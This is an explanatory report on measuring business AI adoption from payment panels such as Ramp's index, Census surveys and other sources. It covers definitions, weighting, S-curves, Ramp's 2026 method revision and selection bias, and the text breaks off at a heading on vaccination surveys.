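# Measuring business adoption of AI with spending, revenue and survey data, and what the measures are worth for forecasting

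## What it means to measure AI adoption

Business adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) means how many companies use AI tools, how heavily they use them, and for what work. Economists follow it to judge how AI may affect productivity and jobs, and investors follow it to judge whether the money now going into data centers and AI companies can earn a return. The evidence comes from spending, revenue and survey data. Companies that process business payments can see which of their customers buy AI products, AI companies disclose their own revenue, and statistical agencies, universities and consultancies ask firms or workers what they use.

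These sources measure AI adoption differently, and their figures for 2026 varied widely. In the spring, 19.8% of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share had reached 25.0% by the start of November, according to Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that 56.8% of the business customers of Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills, bought AI products in October. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said that their organizations regularly use AI, as Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

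The spread is wider still across the research literature, where *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) argues that such gaps do not prove any source wrong, since each source describes different organizations and counts different things. That is fair as a starting point, but any source could still be wrong. A payments index can miscount the AI users among its own customers, and a survey can draw its answers from an unusual set of firms.

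### What counts as adoption

The adoption rate is the share of firms, or of workers, that use or pay for AI in a stated period. Most of the disagreement about this rate starts with what counts as using or paying for AI.

The loosest definition of adoption is any use at all. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly household survey, researchers ask workers whether they use generative AI (the kind that produces text, images, audio or video on request) for their job. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 41% did in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Counting any use therefore gives a figure more than three times as high as counting daily use.

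Ramp (2026) uses payment as the test instead, counting a firm as an adopter in any month in which it pays any amount for an AI product or service. This excludes firms whose staff use only free chatbots or personal accounts, but includes firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

Every two weeks, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". Willison (2026) traces the question's several versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Before November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. Among manufacturers, the recorded rate was 7.5 percentage points higher under the new wording, a rise of 159% by Allen's calculation. Few factories can have adopted AI in the weeks between the two readings,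 so most of the rise presumably came from the change in wording.

AI use by workers also differs from AI use by the firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a special set of AI questions in the Census survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23%. Some employees use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and some firms use AI in a function without any worker using it for tasks.

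A firm that passes all of these tests may still use very little AI. In the same Census data, 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer functions. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, concludes that firms are only beginning to deploy AI when they adopt it.

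### Adoption and intensity

Intensity is how much an adopter uses or spends, for example in dollars per employee per month. It can grow greatly while the adoption rate stays the same.

In an invented example, Alder, an accounting practice with 40 employees, pays $20 per employee per month for chatbot subscriptions, or $800 in all. Birch, a software company with 10 employees, pays $100 per employee, or $1,000. A year later Alder's bill is the same. Birch now runs coding agents, AI programs that write and test software with little supervision, and spends $5,000 per employee, or $50,000 a month. The adoption rate is 100% at both dates, but total monthly spending has risen about 28-fold, from $1,800 to $50,800. If a third firm then buys a single $20 subscription, the number of adopters rises by half and total spending hardly changes.

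Ramp's customers went through a milder version of this in September 2026. Adoption rose by 0.6 percentage points, while median spending among the 1% of paying firms that spend most per employee rose by about 12%, to $9,568 per employee, compared with $15.70 at the median paying firm. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a shift in focus from adoption to intensity because the share of businesses using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%". That reason looks premature, since the index was still at 56.8% in October. A better reason is that a yes-or-no measure cannot register any growth inside firms already counted as adopters.

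### Who produces the figures, and how fast

Payment data come from companies such as Ramp, which sees its customers' card purchases, invoices and bank transfers. Ramp publishes an adoption figure each month, and the one for October 2026 came out on November 11. Revenue figures come from the AI companies, which choose when to release them and often give them as a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year. Surveys vary in speed. McKinsey runs its survey once a year, and it collected answers from May 4 to June 8, 2026 and published them in late August. The Census Bureau is much quicker. Firms that answered between October 5 and 18 reported on the two weeks up to October 4, and the Bureau released the results on October 22.

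So the best official survey is about as fast as payment data, at least for this topic. The larger advantage of payment data is that it includes amounts and sellers' names, which a two-week yes-or-no question does not.

### Populations, samples and weights

A population is the whole group being described, and a sample is the part of it that is observed. The population for the Census survey is nearly all US businesses with employees, outside farming and a few other fields. Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million of these businesses and contacts 200,000 every two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Answering is voluntary, and Bonney and colleagues report that only around 10% responded while the survey included its special AI questions.

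Ramp's sample is more than 85,000 American firms that chose to become its customers. Even careful readers sometimes generalize from such a sample to all businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited Ramp's index for the statement that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but the index supports that statement only for businesses on Ramp.

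Weights are the usual bridge between sample and population. A firm weight is the number of firms in the population for which one respondent stands. Suppose that the Bureau writes to 100 small firms in one state and 10 answer. It then multiplies the weight of each of the 10 by ten, so that small firms in that state keep their place in the national total. A second correction does the same by industry and size. The adoption rate follows from one formula:

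rate = (sum of the weights of firms that use AI) ÷ (sum of the weights of all firms that answered)

This gives a firm-weighted rate, in which a bakery and a bank each count as one business. To get an employment-weighted rate, the analyst multiplies each firm's weight by its number of employees. The bank then counts for far more. The choice matters a great deal, as five invented firms show, each standing only for itself:

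| Firm | Employees | Uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No |
| B | 5 | No |
| C | 10 | No |
| D | 30 | No |
| E | 150 | Yes |

Only Firm E, one of the five firms, uses AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 20%. Firm E employs 150 of the 200 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 75%. Both rates are correct, but the second is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, which is easy to misread as the share of workers who use AI themselves. If only 30 of Firm E's employees use AI, the share of workers who use it is 15%.

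In the United States, likewise, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but provide 56.2% of employment. They also have the highest adoption rates in the surveys that Allen compares, so weighting by employment raises the measured rate. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that in 2018, well before ChatGPT, fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, while the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%. In the recent Census data, the rate is 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

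However, weighting explains only part of the difference between surveys. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% with an employment-weighted 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, and suggests that firm size accounts for a considerable share of the gap. But weighting the Census Bureau's own rate by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest must come from other differences, such as how the questions are worded, who answers them, and which firms agree to take part.

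### The S-shaped curve

Forecasts of adoption usually assume that the share of users follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing slowly at first, fastest at about the midpoint, and slowly again as it nears its final level. Griliches (1960) found this pattern almost everywhere American farmers took up hybrid corn. Combines and corn pickers spread in the same way.

Hall and Khan (2003) describe one mechanism that produces an S-shaped adoption curve. People learn of a technology from neighbors who use it, so adoption speeds up as the number of users grows, then slows when few people are left to tell. The curve can also arise without word of mouth, if buyers differ in how much they value the technology and its price falls steadily.

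The standard equation for the S is the logistic curve, which, as Stokey (2018) notes, fits adoption within each of Griliches's areas well:

F(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

F(t) is the share of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about K from early data. Suppose two technologies both start at 2% of firms with r at 0.7 a year, so that adoption nearly doubles in the first year, but one has a ceiling of 30% and the other 90%. After two years they stand at 6.7% and 7.6%, and rewording a survey question could change the measured rate by more than that difference. After eight years they stand at 29% and 77%.

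The ceiling may also move. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that new capabilities raise it, so a curve with a fixed K comes out too low. It proposes stacking three curves, one for each successive wave of AI. That is plausible, but each curve has its own ceiling, speed and midpoint, and a short series doesn't contain enough data to estimate all nine numbers reliably.

AI adoption data are also less smooth than the corn data. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to McKinsey's nine annual readings from 2017 to 2025, and the curve accounts for only 70% of their variation. The paper attributes this to adoption not following a clean S-curve in those years. But McKinsey also changed its definition of AI use three times, from use in a core part of the business or at scale in 2017 to regular use in at least one function in 2025. Some of the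 irregularity may therefore come from changes in the survey question.

### What forecasters want from the data

A forecaster wants to know the current level of AI adoption, how fast it is growing, and roughly how high it could go, and wants some indication of how useful buyers find AI. No single source provides all of this.

A representative survey is the natural choice for measuring the level of adoption. Growth is harder to compare because the result depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting level. Ramp's rate rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September 2026, and the Census rate rose by 7.3 points between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026. Relative to its starting level, however, the Census rate grew more, by about 42% compared with about 28% for Ramp's. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, growth changes over time on both measures,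 so it isn't safe to forecast by assuming that either will stay constant.

Usefulness is the hardest to measure. A firm that keeps paying for AI, and pays more over time, presumably sees some value in it, but Benaich points out that a payment does not establish active use, let alone a financial return. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, the share of respondents whose organizations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at about 37%.

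Estimates also differ in the date they refer to. A nowcast estimates a present or very recent quantity before the official figure exists, while a forecast estimates a quantity for a future period. When Ramp published its October payments on November 11, 2026, firms were still answering the Census Bureau's questions about the two weeks to November 1. An economist who used those payments to estimate the coming Census result would have been nowcasting. Using the same payments to estimate the Census result for November 2027 would have been forecasting, and would also have required an assumption about the shape of the adoption curve.

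The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, so their answers can serve as a forecast. TechInformed (2026) describes a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis that checks those expectations against later answers. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Firms' forecast in the last quarter of 2025 was much closer. They expected a share of a little over 20%, and the share two quarters later was slightly above 21%. Two comparisons are too few to show how reliable these forecasts are, and Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolations from the recent past are prone to major errors while AI keeps changing. A nowcast is less prone to such errors because it extends only a few weeks past the last official figure and can soon be corrected using the next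 one.

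## How card and invoice payments become an adoption index

The Ramp AI Index is a monthly AI adoption rate calculated from the payments of Ramp's business customers. Ramp (2025) launched it in the spring of 2025 with data from just over 30,000 firms, and by late 2026 it covered more than 85,000. These firms form a spend panel, the set of firms whose card, invoice and bank payments one payment company can see. Ramp issues corporate cards, but it reports that most of its payment volume comes from invoices.

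### From a payment to a percentage

Cedar is an invented dental practice with 12 employees. In October its manager puts a $25 chatbot subscription on a Ramp card. An IT contractor sends Cedar a $900 invoice for ten ChatGPT seats and other services, and Cedar pays it through Ramp by bank transfer. Cedar uploads the receipt and the invoice.

Ramp uses models to read both documents line by line. It can recognize the chatbot subscription from the merchant's name alone, because the seller makes AI products. The contractor's name doesn't indicate AI, so Ramp can recognize that purchase only from the line for the ChatGPT seats. One recognized payment of any positive amount makes Cedar an adopter for October, and Cedar would count the same if it had spent $50,000.

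Further models place Cedar in an industry and a size group. Ramp predicts the industry under NAICS, the standard North American classification, and estimates size from internal and outside data on revenue and employee numbers. The adoption rate is then a simple share:

rate = (firms with at least one AI payment in the month) ÷ (firms in the panel)

Ramp doesn't mention weighting firms in its description of the method, so each customer appears to count equally. It publishes adoption rates by firm size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights.

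Under the one-payment rule, a single payment wrongly labeled as AI makes a non-buyer count as an adopter, while a firm that buys several AI products still counts even if the models miss all but one of them. If a firm makes 200 payments a month and the models wrongly label one ordinary payment in 10,000 as AI, about 2% of non-buyers will count as adopters. Ramp's published method gives no error rate for its models, so the actual share could be higher or lower.

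The denominator also matters because the panel keeps growing. Suppose that 45% of 50,000 customers pay for AI, and 35,000 new customers join, of whom 60% already pay for it. The index rises to 51% although no firm has changed what it buys. For a separate index of how businesses divide their spending, Ramp addresses this by comparing only firms active in consecutive months. It also excludes the period when a new customer is still moving its payments to Ramp, and the decline when a customer leaves. Ramp does not mention any of these steps in its method for the AI index. Without them, a firm that had moved its invoices to Ramp but not yet its cards could be counted as a non-adopter for months.

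### The levels in late 2026

In October 2026, the latest month, 56.8% of firms on Ramp paid for AI, up from the 44.8% that Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gave for October 2025. Kharazian reports that 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI (listed as xAI in earlier releases).

The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, well above the overall rate, because many firms pay both. At least 28.6% of all firms on Ramp must pay both, about half of those that pay for any AI. One company's share can therefore rise without the other's falling.

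The latest full breakdown by sector and size is for September, when the overall rate was 55.9%:

| Group | Share paying for AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% |
| Retail trade | 49.9% |
| Construction | 43.2% |
| Healthcare | 42.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% |
| Large businesses | 65.7% |
| Medium-sized businesses | 62.5% |
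| Small businesses | 50.0% |

The gap between the highest and lowest of these sectors is 47 percentage points, three times the gap between large and small firms. If the overall rate is a plain average, the rates for each size group imply that small businesses make up between 53% and 62% of the firms in the panel.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now carries the index in FRED, its free public database of economic statistics, where users can easily plot it beside official figures. In October 2026, the FRED Blog announced 14 Ramp series, which show adoption overall and by provider, industry and company size. The series titles include the words "by Ramp Businesses" to show whom they cover.

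### What the rule misses and miscounts

Free use is the largest gap in payment data. Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) reports that 83% of about 700 small business owners surveyed in July 2026 said they used AI, including features inside other software. In the same month, only about 16% of the bank's small business customers paid for AI tools with a Chase business credit card. The two groups differ, since some of the owners do not bank with Chase, and some firms pay by other means. Even so, the 67-point difference is hard to explain without a good deal of free or bundled use.

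Card and invoice data also miss employees who use personal accounts for work and AI that comes with software a firm already buys. Google includes its Gemini models in Workspace, its package of email and office programs, and a Workspace bill may not mention AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that Google's share was only 4.3% in December 2025, but Ramp acknowledged that it was probably undercounting firms that got Gemini through Workspace.

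Ramp can miss AI purchases made through a cloud provider. VentureBeat (2026) describes a service that lets firms use Anthropic's platform through their existing billing with Amazon Web Services. The payment then goes to Amazon, and Ramp can recognize the AI purchase only if the bill or receipt itemizes it. This may have little effect on the overall adoption rate, since a firm that buys models through its cloud bill may well pay for another AI product directly, but it could still make Anthropic's share too low.

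The index also counts a firm that tries a $20 subscription for one month as an adopter in that month, just like a firm with thousands of daily users. Such trials are common. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) sorted paying firms by how often and how much they paid, and found nearly 1.8 consistent payers for each sporadic one in 2025, so sporadic payers made up more than a third of the total.

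Annual contracts can cause the opposite error. Read literally, Ramp's rule counts a firm that pays for a year of AI in January as an adopter in January but not in the following 11 months, even though its staff use the product all year. Ramp says it draws on contract data as well as transactions, but doesn't say whether it spreads an annual payment over the year. If it doesn't, the index will understate adoption among firms that pay annually, and may jump in months when many contracts are renewed.

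A higher threshold would remove the smallest trials. Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs used one in a study of hiring. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the study covered nearly 22,000 firms and examined what happened after a firm began spending at least $100 a month on AI. Cedar's $25 subscription would not meet that threshold on its own. But a fixed dollar threshold also excludes very small firms that use AI heavily on one or two cheap subscriptions, so neither rule is right for every purpose.

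Ramp argues that its index probably underestimates adoption, because most of these gaps lower it. That is reasonable for the firms in its panel, but it doesn't follow for American businesses in general. Ramp's customers are also more inclined to buy AI than other firms, which raises the index, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel.

### The June 2026 change of method

In May 2026 Ramp announced that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI for the first time, with 34.4% of firms paying Anthropic in April and 32.3% paying OpenAI. A month later it reported that the May shares were 41% for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI.

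Growth accounts for well under half of Anthropic's rise and none of OpenAI's. In the June release Ramp gave the change since April as a rise of 2.5 percentage points for Anthropic and a fall of 0.1 points for OpenAI. Subtracting those changes from the May levels shows what April looked like under the new method:

| Company | April, as first published | April, implied by the June release | May |
|---|---|---|---|
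| Anthropic | 34.4% | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 39.6% | 39.5% |

On the new basis, OpenAI was still about one point ahead in April and Anthropic passed it in May, a month later than Ramp had announced and the press had widely reported. Ramp nevertheless described Anthropic as "remaining the leader" in its June release.

Ramp explained the change only briefly, saying it had updated its tracking "to better capture enterprise spend on OpenAI and Anthropic", and it did not publish the old and new rules side by side. The revision raised OpenAI's April share by 7.3 points and Anthropic's by 4.1, so Ramp had evidently been failing to recognize many payments to both companies, and more of those to OpenAI. This fits a complaint OpenAI had made in May. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, a spokesperson said of the company's large business deals, "These are not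 engagements where customers pay with a credit card." The complaint was wrong about the index's design, which already included invoices. Part of the change in the shares may also come from new customers, since the stated size of the panel rose from more than 50,000 firms to more than 70,000 at about the same time.

The revision seems to have left the overall rate unchanged. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) put it at 43.8% for September 2025. The current series shows 55.9% for September 2026, up 12.1 points in a year, which implies the same 43.8% for September 2025. This comparison covers only one month, well before the revision, but the later figures show no sudden jump. The rate rose by 3.8 points in the three months to April 2026 and by 4.6 points in the next four months.

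The one-payment rule explains how vendor shares could change so much while the total did not. If a firm already counted as an adopter because it paid for another AI product, finding its OpenAI invoice raises OpenAI's share but not the overall rate. Most of the newly recognized payments must have come from such firms.

The revision also changed the trend in OpenAI's share. The old figures showed it falling from 36.8% in December 2025 to 32.3% in April 2026, an apparent loss of about one customer in eight. The FRED Blog, describing the October version of the series, says OpenAI's share has leveled off since late 2025, so much of the apparent loss was probably a failure to recognize payments. Combining vendor shares from articles published before June 2026 with those from later articles produces a surge that comes mostly from the revision. Using the current download for the whole period avoids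 this problem.

### Smaller revisions

Ramp had changed its models before. Kharazian (2025) explained in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* that an update had improved the detection of new subscriptions and of some spending on APIs, the connections through which a firm's own software calls an AI model. Ramp had initially reported that adoption fell by 0.5 points in June 2025, but after the update the fall was 0.1 points.

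Figures for recent months also change as more data arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* first put Anthropic's share for August 2026 at 43.8% and OpenAI's at 39.8%, and the next release had both 0.3 percentage points lower. Ramp must have changed the set of firms, reclassified some payments or taken account of refunds, because payments that show up late in the data can only add adopters when the set of firms is fixed.

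Spending figures are revised much more. The same August release reported that median monthly spending among the top 1% of paying firms had fallen by 9.7%, from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August. Ramp warned that this group is small and its figures volatile. A month later its dashboard showed $8,568 for August, 19% above the first figure and about 7% above the July figure in the original release. Spending therefore rose in August, unless later payments also raised the July figure by more than about 7%.

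### How close adoption is to 100%

The pace of growth in Ramp's own series also counts against its June 2026 remark that adoption was "rapidly approaching 100%". The latest overall rate it had published before that month was 50.6%, for April, and the rate rose 12 points in the 12 months to October. Even if growth kept up that pace, adoption would take about another three and a half years to reach 100%.

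Adoption growth usually slows. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the October 2025 and October 2026 figures, would not reach 90% until about October 2030. The ceiling could easily be lower, since some firms will keep using free or bundled tools and never appear as payers. Even in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, a fifth of Ramp's customers paid nothing for AI in September 2026, and the share that did pay had fallen by 0.1 points since August.

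Ramp may have meant any use of AI, whether or not the business pays for it. Chase's survey figure of 83% would make that claim more reasonable, at least for the small business owners who responded, but Ramp's index does not measure unpaid use.

### What Ramp sells

Besides cards, bill payment and expense software, Ramp sells Token Spend Management, which imports a customer's usage and billing records from AI providers. (A token is the small unit of text by which AI companies bill for use of their models.) Ramp says it declines hedge funds' requests to buy its data, so it does not earn money directly from the index. It does gain publicity, and news that AI bills are rising is useful to a company that helps firms control them.

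There is no sign that this interest has distorted the figures, and several of Ramp's 2026 letters were skeptical about AI spending. The products matter more because they determine whose payments Ramp can see. Ramp says its customers are growing faster than the average American business and are more willing to try new technology, though software startups make up less than 10% of them. Customers who also use the token product are a narrower group, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes as slightly more technical than the firms in the adoption index. Token data can answer questions that a yes-or-no index can't. For example, Stevens (2026) used them in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* to compare weekday and weekend activity. But they come from a different sample than the index, so the two aren't interchangeable.

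Some other publishers have a more direct stake. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) points out that two venture capital firms that publish well-known AI market surveys have invested in the companies they measure: Menlo Ventures in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. It argues that the surveys' results differ in the direction one would expect from those investments. It also cites an independent panel of roughly 1,000 companies, in which about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. Both shares are well above Ramp's, and Ramp's data puts Anthropic ahead, so even the ranking of the two companies depends on the panel.

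### Other payment panels

The largest comparable source is the bank JPMorganChase, which examined payments by 4.6 million small businesses with Chase deposit accounts between 2019 and 2025. It listed AI providers covering more than 500 tools and counted any payment to a listed provider as an AI payment. The sample includes only firms that had at least ten transactions and $500 of outgoing payments in each of three months of the past year. It excludes firms with more than three deposit accounts or more than three locations.

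The bank calls a firm a user if it pays for AI in a given period, and an adopter if it has ever paid. Firms never lose adopter status, so the published adoption rate can only fall if firms enter or leave the sample. Suppose 10 of 100 firms pay for AI every month of a year, and each month two more firms pay for the first time and then stop after that month. A monthly index like Ramp's would show 12% throughout, while the share that has ever paid would reach 34% by December.

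Chase's *Small Business Pulse*, from another part of the same company, has a design closer to Ramp's. Among small firms that spent anything on a Chase business card in a given month, it measures the share that paid an AI seller. The bank identifies these payments from the description and amount of the card transaction, without itemized receipts.

| Source | Firms observed | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
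| Ramp | Customers of all sizes | Any AI payment in the month by card, invoice or bank transfer | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| JPMorganChase | Small firms with deposit accounts, including those without employees | Any AI payment since 2019 | 17.7% (December 2025) |
| Chase | Small firms that used a business card that month | Any AI payment by card in the month | About 16% (July 2026) |

Even with its more generous rule, JPMorganChase finds a rate far below Ramp's 46.6% for the same month. Its sample includes many people who work alone, and the rate among firms with employees was 26.1%. The card figure omits invoices and bank transfers. It also excludes firms with less than two years of account history, although JPMorganChase found that the newest firms adopt AI fastest. It took about six months for 10% of businesses started in 2025 to pay for AI, compared with 77 months for those started in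 2019.

JPMorganChase describes its 17.7% adoption rate as comparable to the Census Bureau's 17.8% for the same period, but the close match is partly luck because the two measures differ. The Census Bureau counts employers that used AI in the last two weeks, whether paid or free, while the bank counts firms that have ever paid for AI, including those without employees. Among employers alone, the bank's rate is more than eight points higher than the Census Bureau's.

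Stripe, which processes payments for online sellers, measures adoption from the seller's side. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks weekly payments to nearly 20,000 businesses whose core product depends on AI. Stripe finds these sellers through automated reviews of their websites, with some human checking. A conventional software company that adds an AI feature generally doesn't qualify.

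The result is an index of sellers' growth, not an adoption rate. Each week Stripe calculates two ratios of this week's payments to last week's, one for the sellers that were active last week and one for those active this week. It then takes the square root of their product, which gives a Fisher index. For example, say sellers A and B each receive $100 in the first week. In the second week A receives $110, B has closed, and a new seller, C, receives $50. The first ratio is 110 ÷ 200, or 0.55, and the second is 160 ÷ 100, or 1.6. The square root of their product is 0.94, so the index falls by 6%, while total payments fall by 20%.

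Stripe also caps each seller at 5% of the weekly total, so that a few very large sellers can't drive the result. In the year to November 8, 2026, the index rose by 103%. A second version, which follows the typical seller and leaves out any that received nothing in either of two adjacent weeks, rose by 41%. Neither figure measures the number of buyers, because a seller's receipts can double when twice as many customers pay or when the same customers pay twice as much.

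## Who is missing from a spend panel, and what weighting can repair

A spend panel covers only firms that chose a particular payment company. If those firms buy AI more readily than others, the panel will overstate adoption among businesses in general, even if the company recognizes every AI payment correctly. This error is called selection bias. The usual remedy is to reweight the sample to match the population of businesses on known traits such as size and sector.

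### Reweighting a lopsided panel

In an invented economy, 80% of firms are small and 20% are larger. AI adoption is 15% among the small firms and 40% among the larger ones, so the true overall rate is 20% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40%). A payment company in this economy has a customer panel made up of 40% small firms and 60% larger ones. If its customers adopt AI at the same rate as other firms of their size, the adoption rate in the panel is 30% (0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 40%).

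That error comes entirely from the mix of sizes, so an analyst who knows the true mix can remove it. Each small customer gets a weight of 2 (80 ÷ 40) and each larger customer a weight of one third (20 ÷ 60). The weighted rate is the correct 20%.

Suppose the customers also adopt AI more than other firms of their size, perhaps because managers who try new payment software also like to try AI. Adoption is 30% among the small customers and 60% among the larger ones. The panel then shows 48%, and the same weights lower it only to 36%.

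| Customers' behavior | Panel rate | After reweighting | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt like other firms of their size | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Adopt more than other firms of their size | 48% | 36% | 20% |

With the keener customers, reweighting removes 12 of the 28 points of error. The other 16 come from differences between customers and non-customers of the same size, which weights based on size can't correct.

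Ramp's panel seems to have this problem. Ramp acknowledges that most American firms are smaller than its typical customer, so weighting by size should lower its index. But the lowest rate for any size group in September 2026 was 50.0%, for small businesses, so no set of size weights can bring the overall rate below that. The Census Bureau found that about 25% of firms used AI in early October. Weighting by sector could lower Ramp's index further, but not to the Census figure, because the lowest rate Ramp publishes for any sector is 33.0%, for accommodation and food. Free use can't explain the gap either, since the Census survey counts it and Ramp doesn't.

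Other traits may matter more than size and sector. The financial journalist 许 reports in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, using Ramp's data, that start-ups backed by venture capital spend $76 per employee per month on AI, more than ten times as much as companies owned by private equity firms. Two software companies with 50 employees each could therefore have very different AI bills. Ramp has begun to break down its data by funding background, so an analyst with a good count of venture-backed firms in the whole economy could weight by it. There is no official count for a trait like willingness to try new technology.

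Ramp also argues that other businesses "should and will end up learning from" its customers, so trends in its data indicate where business in general is going. This forecast holds only if other firms later follow the same path. Some may not, since a bakery that never signs up for an expense platform may also never need a coding agent.

### How large the error can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of any sample, whether or not anyone drew it at random. Applied to AI adoption, it reads:

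panel rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across all firms in the population, between being in the panel and adopting AI, f is the share of the population in the panel, and σ is the standard deviation of adoption. If adoption is a yes-or-no trait, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true adoption rate. The error is proportional to both ρ and σ, and if they stay the same, a smaller f makes the error larger.

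To derive this, let Y be 1 for a firm that adopts AI and 0 for one that doesn't, and let R be 1 for a firm in the panel and 0 for one outside it. The panel rate is the population average of R × Y divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. This is only algebra, so it holds however firms came to be in the panel. It does assume that the recorded values are right, so payments that Ramp's models misread add further error.

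Applying the formula to Ramp requires the number of American firms with employees. The Annual Business Survey found about 5.9 million in 2023 (Census Bureau, 2025). Another Census program counted 5.58 million with fewer than 500 employees that year (cited in Census Bureau, 2026). There are too few larger firms to explain the difference of about 300,000, so the programs must count firms differently. Six million is a reasonable round number, and using the lower count would change the result below by less than one percentage point.

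With 85,000 firms in the panel, f is 1.42% and the middle term is 8.34. If true adoption is 20%, σ is 0.4. With a correlation of 0.05, which Meng uses as an illustration, the error is 0.05 × 8.34 × 0.4, or about 17 percentage points, so the panel would show adoption of about 37%.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.05 between adopting AI and being in the panel means that adopters are 2.3 times as likely as non-adopters to be in the panel (2.6% compared with 1.1%). The correlation can't exceed 0.24 here, even if every firm in the panel is an adopter.

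Meng also converts such an error into an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. It is approximately f ÷ (1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation, or about six firms here. The textbook margin of error for 85,000 firms, which ignores selection, would be about 0.3 percentage points.

| Correlation | Panel shows (true rate 20%) | Adopters' chance of being in the panel, relative to non-adopters | Equally accurate random sample |
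|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 21.7% | 1.1 times | 575 firms |
| 0.02 | 26.7% | 1.5 times | 36 firms |
| 0.05 | 36.7% | 2.3 times | 6 firms |
| 0.10 | 53.4% | 4.6 times | 1 firm |

The result depends heavily on the correlation, and estimating that requires an outside figure, because the panel has no data on the firms it leaves out. After the 2016 US presidential election, Meng compared a large survey with the actual vote and found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation that small made 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

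If the Census Bureau survey's 25.0% were the true adoption rate in October 2026, Ramp's 56.8% would imply that adopters were roughly four times as likely as non-adopters to be in its panel, and that the correlation between adopting AI and being in the panel was about 0.09. This estimate is crude because it attributes the whole gap between the two sources to selection, even though they also define adoption differently.

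A bigger panel doesn't necessarily reduce the error. In the formula, the error shrinks as f grows only if the correlation stays the same. If Ramp doubled its customers and adopters were still 2.3 times as likely as non-adopters to be among them, the panel would still show 37%, because its mix of adopters and non-adopters wouldn't have changed. The correlation would have risen from 0.05 to 0.07, offsetting the growth in f. Growth reduces the error only if new customers are less likely to use AI than existing ones.

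The weighted version of Meng's identity shows that good weights reduce the correlation, but uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. If the weights average 1, the effective size is the actual size divided by 1 plus the variance of the weights. In the invented economy, the weights of 2 and one third have a variance of 0.67, so a panel of 85,000 has an effective size of about 51,000. That loss is trivial compared with a bias of many points. An analyst with a panel this large should nearly always reweight, but should expect much of the error to remain.

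### The vaccination surveys

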